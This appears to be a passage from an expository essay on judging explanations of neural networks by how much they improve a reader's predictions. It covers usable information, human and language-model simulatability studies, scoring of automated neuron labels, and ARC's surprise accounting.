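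A word also saves space if people use it often. Suppose a definition takes 200 bits and a name takes 10. Using the concept 20 times takes 4,000 bits if we repeat the definition each time, but 400 if we define the name once and then use it. The name saves bits from the second use, but it may save effort only after the reader has learned it. This may be why names did not help with the alien rules.

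Hewitt and colleagues think that useful words are neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to nearly everything and conveys very little. Similarly, they think a complete account of a network's arithmetic is too detailed, and a list of its inputs and outputs leaves out too much.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that relying on existing words would make communication cumbersome, even if longer phrases could describe any new concept. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would also find it hard to form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

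Hewitt and colleagues expect the concepts of systems that surpass people to diverge from ours. Another objection to new words is that we won't need them, because machines will come to share our concepts as they improve. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) offer some support for Hewitt and colleagues' view in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They examined a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. This is only one network, though, and its deeper layers may contain the same concepts in a form the test could not detect.

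Hewitt and colleagues concede that naming a concept is different from understanding it. They say that a successful new word should refer to something just beyond what people already understand, which they can learn with help. By this standard, a word for one of AlphaZero's concepts might help a grandmaster but not a beginner.

In their own experiments, they taught new words to a language model, not to people. They added the words to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent them. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, another made the answers more varied, and a third, "good_M", stood for the model's own concept of a good answer.

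The follow-up *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) has models explain in ordinary language what a new word means to them. This could save people a lot of study, but the explanation would also be an English description, so readers might again fill it with their own assumptions. Researchers could test whether people had learned what "good_M" means by showing them some of the model's answers and asking which ones the model would rate highly.

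## Judging a description by the predictions it supports

A prediction test can be applied to a whole description as well as to a single new word. Under this proposal, a description is good to the extent that it improves a reader's predictions about the network. The measure needs no separate term for the reader's effort, because a description that is too hard to use won't improve anyone's predictions.

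Suppose a network assigns each input one of four labels. A reader who knows nothing about the network gives each label a probability of 0.25, so reporting the actual label takes 2 bits per case. With a 100-bit description, the reader gives the right label a probability of 0.8. Reporting it then takes −log2 0.8, or 0.32 bits, which saves 1.68 bits per case. A 40-bit description raises the probability only to 0.4 and saves 0.68 bits per case. The longer description takes 60 more bits but saves one more bit per case, so it uses fewer bits in total when there are more than 60 cases.

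| Cases | Net saving, 100-bit description | Net saving, 40-bit description |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −50 | −20 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 68 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 1,578 | 638 |

This is still a two-part code, but the second part now depends on what a particular reader predicts. A description can also make predictions worse. Suppose a reader gives one label a probability of 0.8, divides the rest equally among the other three, and is right half the time. A correct prediction leaves 0.32 bits to encode and a wrong one leaves 3.91, for an average of 2.11. That is more than the 2 bits left if the reader ignores the description and gives all four labels equal probability.

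### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a general form of this calculation. Let V be the set of ways of predicting that are open to a reader. The usable information that X gives this reader about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y) is the average number of bits needed to report Y using the best predictor in V that does not see X, and H_V(Y|X) is the average using the best predictor in V that does see X. In the example, Y is the label, X is the input together with the 100-bit description, and the usable information is 1.68 bits per case.

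If V contains every possible function, this is Claude Shannon's standard measure of information, which doesn't account for the reader's limits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates the difference with encryption. An encrypted text contains as much Shannon information as the original, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use less of it. Decrypting the text restores the usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory no calculation on X can increase the information it contains about Y.

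The same effect can make a longer description better. Suppose Y is 1 if two random bits differ and 0 if they match, and the reader can only add up weighted inputs and turn the total into a probability. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) discusses such readers, called linear predictors. The two bits determine Y, but this reader can't do better than guessing. Y equals the sum of the bits minus twice their product, so the reader can predict Y almost perfectly if we also supply the product. The product adds a full bit of usable information despite adding no Shannon information. The named intermediate results in the longer leap-year rule help a person in a similar way.

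We know exactly what V contains for a linear predictor, but not for a person. The definition also assumes that the reader finds the best predictor in V, while a real reader may overlook it. So researchers have to test people to measure what they get out of a description.

### Asking people to predict a network

Such tests measure *simulatability*, which is how well a reader can predict a model's output on new inputs after seeing an explanation. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested 1,150 people recruited online. The explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them when making predictions, because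 a heatmap could reveal the answer without helping anyone understand how the network works.

Each person worked on one of three problems. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background. The second used two families of leaves that beginners find hard to tell apart, and the third used two species of fox that the network often confused. In the first and third problems, the researchers chose images so that the network was wrong on half of them. Someone who always named the right animal would therefore have matched the network's answer on only half the images.

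The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last test for three of the six heatmap methods.

| What participants saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| A heatmap unrelated to the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Saliency | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |

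Across the three tests, Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves, and Saliency and SmoothGrad helped most with leaves. No method reliably helped with foxes. If participants had been equally confident about every photo, and their confidence had matched their accuracy, the improvement from 62.9% to 84.1% would have saved about 0.3 bits per photo, out of a possible 1 bit for a choice between two answers.

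Colin and colleagues also estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of the heatmaps by compressing them as JPEG images. For huskies and wolves, the methods with simpler heatmaps tended to be more useful, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. With only six methods per problem, this is limited evidence about length, but it links a measure of compression to what people could predict. A standard measure of faithfulness had little relation to usefulness, and the relation may even have been negative.

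Their explanation for the foxes is that a heatmap shows which part of the image the network uses, but not which feature of that part matters. Knowing that the network uses the ears doesn't help someone who can't tell whether it responds to the ears' length or their shape. They found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. If this explanation is right, a shorter or more faithful heatmap would still not show people which feature to look for.

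### Explanations of a single answer

A language model can explain its answer, and a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's answers to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability* and divides it into generality and precision. An explanation is general if it reveals how the model would handle other inputs, and precise if the reader's predictions match what the model does.

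Suppose a model answers that a whale is not a fish because it breathes air. A reader would expect the same answer for a dolphin, and for a lungfish, which also breathes air. If the model answers that a lungfish is a fish, the explanation was imprecise. The explanation also doesn't specify whether every animal that breathes water is a fish, so the reader can't use it to predict the model's answer for a crab, and it saves no bits in such cases.

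To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to account for what the reader could have predicted without it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the reader sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, predicts the model's answer to the new question, and then predicts again after seeing the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also compares predictions before and after an explanation, with both people and language models as readers. People who make predictions twice may improve through practice, so Colin and colleagues used separate groups.

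### Language models as readers

Tests with people are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as readers. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that labels short biographies by occupation. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

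On several datasets, the readers scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The explanations usually added little. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked the class "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it. The average score was 71.2% with both methods.

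Poché and colleagues suggest that the readers mostly solved the classification task themselves, but acknowledge that the explanations may instead have contained little that was new to the readers. The explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task was harder to solve directly.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the reader has to learn what each label means. But an explanation can then succeed just by revealing the name. Poché and colleagues tested a trivial explanation that linked each label to its class, for example "Class_0" to "surgeon". It outscored every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier recognises a surgeon.

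They recommend testing more of the classifier's mistakes, including a trivial explanation like this one for comparison, and using several language models as readers. Using several models may not help much if they tend to respond in the same way, and three of the four used here agreed on about 85% of their predictions.

A language model may also succeed where a person would fail, because it can use long lists or unfamiliar notation that people can't follow. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero concepts that another AI system had already learned, yet one grandmaster hardly improved. A high score from an AI reader shows that the description contains information that reader can use. Researchers would need to show that people and the AI reader do better with the same descriptions before treating the score as a measure of human comprehension.

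### Scoring the labels of neurons and features

Researchers also use AI readers to check the labels that they give to individual neurons and features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the best-known method. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes its steps:

1. GPT-4 reads five passages of 64 tokens on which a neuron was highly active, along with its activity on each token, scaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
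2. It writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activity on each token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but they were worse than those written by people. Some papers still use the same score, including *NeuronScope* (2026).

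A correlation measures less than a bit count would, because it ignores scale. If a neuron's activity on four tokens is 0, 0, 8 and 2, a reader who predicts 0, 0, 4 and 1 gets a perfect correlation, although the nonzero predictions are half the true values.

The way researchers select the texts can also affect the score more than the explanation does. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines 400 neurons from the 2023 study, whose files list the passages with the highest activity first. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity on the first five passages and none on the rest has a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data.

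In a newer test called fuzzing, a language model reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the feature's label. On one public site, the passages in which the feature is active are usually centred on the token with the highest activity. Chen tried saying "yes" whenever the centre token was marked, and this was right 97.9% of the time, counting active and inactive passages equally. A Gemini model tested in 2025 scored 86.4% on the same kind of test, and a Llama model scored 81.2%.

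The site had not stored the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. When Chen instead assumed random positions for the marks on inactive passages, the rule's score fell to 88.0% and its advantage over the language models was no longer clear. The language models also showed little sign of using the marks' positions in the few cases where this could be detected. So the models may have been reading the labels, but their scores alone aren't enough to show it.

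Chen cut ordinary text at random places to remove the clue, and went back to predicting activity on each token. Jev, a newer commercial model, reached a correlation of 0.331 on 49 features. When Chen gave it the explanation of a different feature, the correlation fell to 0.013. A smaller open model reached 0.194 with the correct explanation and 0.019 with the wrong one. These comparisons are good evidence that both models used the explanations, but even Jev's correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activity.

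*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices about the testing procedure account for most of the variation in scores for automated labels. A label can also score well without identifying the feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) discusses a set of labels in which 101 features share the description "plural nouns". A reader given this label needs another 6.7 bits to know which of the 101 features it refers to. The paper proposes testing whether a judge can use a label to distinguish texts that activate the feature it describes from texts that activate that feature's closest neighbours.

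### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has a way of scoring explanations that needs no human reader. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), it asks how surprising a network's behaviour remains once we have an explanation of it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

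The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been otherwise. The second counts the bits needed to report the behaviour to someone who has the explanation. Compact proofs have to allow for the worst case wherever something is unexplained. ARC instead assumes there is no further structure until someone points it out. Similarly, most people would estimate that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, although nobody has proved it.

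ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each receive all eight inputs, and an OR gate at the end combines their results. An OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one of its inputs is true, and an AND gate only if both are. NOT gates reverse some of the signals. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
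|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE takes one bit, like a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces this to 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to about 78%. The pattern of AND and OR gates shows that one half is the opposite of the other. If the top half computes "A and B", for example, the bottom half computes "not A, or not B". One of them is always true, so the circuit always outputs TRUE.

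The table also shows why searching for explanations by their total surprise could be hard. Noticing the NOT gates saves only 0.08 bits, though it is more than half of the complete explanation. Someone who stopped searching because the total barely changed would miss the other 84 bits.

The description "It always outputs TRUE" is enough to predict the circuit's output in all 256 cases. Surprise accounting doesn't count it as an explanation, because nobody has derived it from the gates. Checking every case would show only that the description holds 256 times for no apparent reason, which leaves 256 bits of surprise, the same as with no explanation.

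ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) uses this measure to define full understanding. Training selects one set of weights out of many, and the strength of this selection can also be measured in bits. Someone fully understands a network if the total surprise in their explanation is no greater than this number of bits. ARC thinks it has probably achieved this for a network with 10 weights that picks the smaller of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, 22 of which come from finding that two pairs of quantities are equal to within one part in 2,048.

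A larger network, with 432 weights, finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers worked out what several of its neurons do. For example, one neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. But they could not combine these findings into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, so they do not claim to understand the network.

### Explanations that people need not read

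ARC now focuses less on surprise accounting than on comparing two ways to estimate a network's average output. The usual way is to run the network on random inputs. ARC wants an algorithm that uses an explanation of the network to make an estimate at least as accurate in the same computing time.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of what this could achieve. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. Running the network until a disaster occurs would take about 10^18 tries. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million tries in total, and multiply the results.

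A person can follow that example, but ARC expects most of the structure in neural networks to be too complex for people to understand fully. Its explanations could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, because only the algorithm has to use them. Interpretability researchers often pursue reliable warnings and human comprehension together, but if ARC succeeds, people might get reliable warnings about a network without being able to pass any of the four tests of comprehension.

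In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director estimates a roughly 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

### Predicting without explaining

A lookup table can predict a network's answers perfectly on the inputs it lists, but counting the table's length and testing it on new inputs are enough to rule out most tables as good descriptions. In the example with four labels, a table of the network's answers to 1,000 inputs takes 2,000 bits and saves 2,000 bits on those inputs, so there is no net saving. It saves nothing on any other input.

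Sometimes a lookup table is the right explanation. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, there may be no shorter description. ARC accepts a lookup table when no other explanation has a lower total surprise. A person could look things up in such a table, as in a phone book.

A copy of the network is a harder case because it predicts every output perfectly, including on new inputs. It saves 0.32 bits per case compared with the 100-bit description, so if the copy takes a million bits, it has the better total after about 3.1 million cases, which a busy network could handle in a day. The copy would then score better, even though a reader learns nothing from it about how the network works.

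If V contains only what people can work out unaided in a reasonable time, the copy has no usable information. But a person could run the copy on a laptop and predict everything, so whoever applies the test has to specify which tools and how much time the reader has. Banning computers is reasonable when the aim is to measure comprehension, but it would make less sense for someone who only needs accurate predictions.

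Even a short, usable description may support accurate predictions without explaining much. Someone told that ARC's 432-weight network finds the second-largest of ten numbers can predict 95.3% of its outputs. This description reduces the information needed to specify each output from 3.3 bits to about 0.4 on average. But it describes the task the network was trained to do, and it doesn't help predict which 4.7% of cases the network will get wrong.

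### Changing the network or its inputs

Researchers can make the test harder by asking the reader to predict what happens after a change to the network. An ordinary lookup table would fail because it lists outputs only for the unchanged network. Someone could add the effect of removing each part, but the table would also need entries for combinations of parts, and 10,000 parts form about 50 million pairs and many more groups of three or more. A second network trained only to imitate the first one's outputs would also fail, because its parts need not correspond to those of the original. An exact copy would pass, since the reader could make the same change to the copy and run it. The harder test therefore still needs the limit on the reader's tools.

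These questions can reveal weaknesses that ordinary predictions miss. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations from the study by Bills and colleagues by checking whether each neuron was active on exactly the texts its explanation implied, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts named. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* is more favourable, reporting that an experiment by Bills and colleagues showed correlation to be a reasonable stand-in for causal importance.

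It makes sense to score these abilities separately, because someone who wants to monitor a model may only need to predict when a neuron is active, while someone who wants to change the model needs to predict what the change will do.

Unusual inputs help to separate descriptions that make nearly the same predictions in ordinary cases. Suppose a network calls an animal a wolf whenever there is snow in the photo, and 95% of ordinary photos show either a wolf in snow or a husky on grass. A reader who thinks the network recognises wolves will predict its answer correctly 95% of the time. A reader who knows about the snow will always be right, but in a test with 20 ordinary photos, the two readers would differ on only about one. If half the photos show wolves on grass or huskies in snow, the first reader's score falls to 50%.

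The researchers had to know about the snow already to choose these photos. With a less familiar network, they may not know which inputs to try. ARC faced a related problem, because an explanation could just state the average output that the algorithm was supposed to work out. ARC now requires good answers to questions chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, so stating only the average is no longer enough. However, random questions may rarely include the unusual cases that matter most.

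ARC also usually forbids its algorithm to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, an explanation suggests that its average output is 0, and the algorithm finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. The algorithm must then estimate the average as 0.0001, because the explanation gives no reason to expect the same output elsewhere, even though most people would conclude that the output is usually 1. Running an opaque copy of the network on a few examples would therefore not count as understanding it.

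Researchers can't hold people to such a strict rule, but they can ask them to predict what the network does on inputs for which past examples are a poor guide. Gao and colleagues tested themselves this way when they used their bracket circuit to predict the network's mistakes on long lists. It would be a stronger test to give new readers the circuit and lists of different lengths, and ask them which lists the network would close incorrectly.
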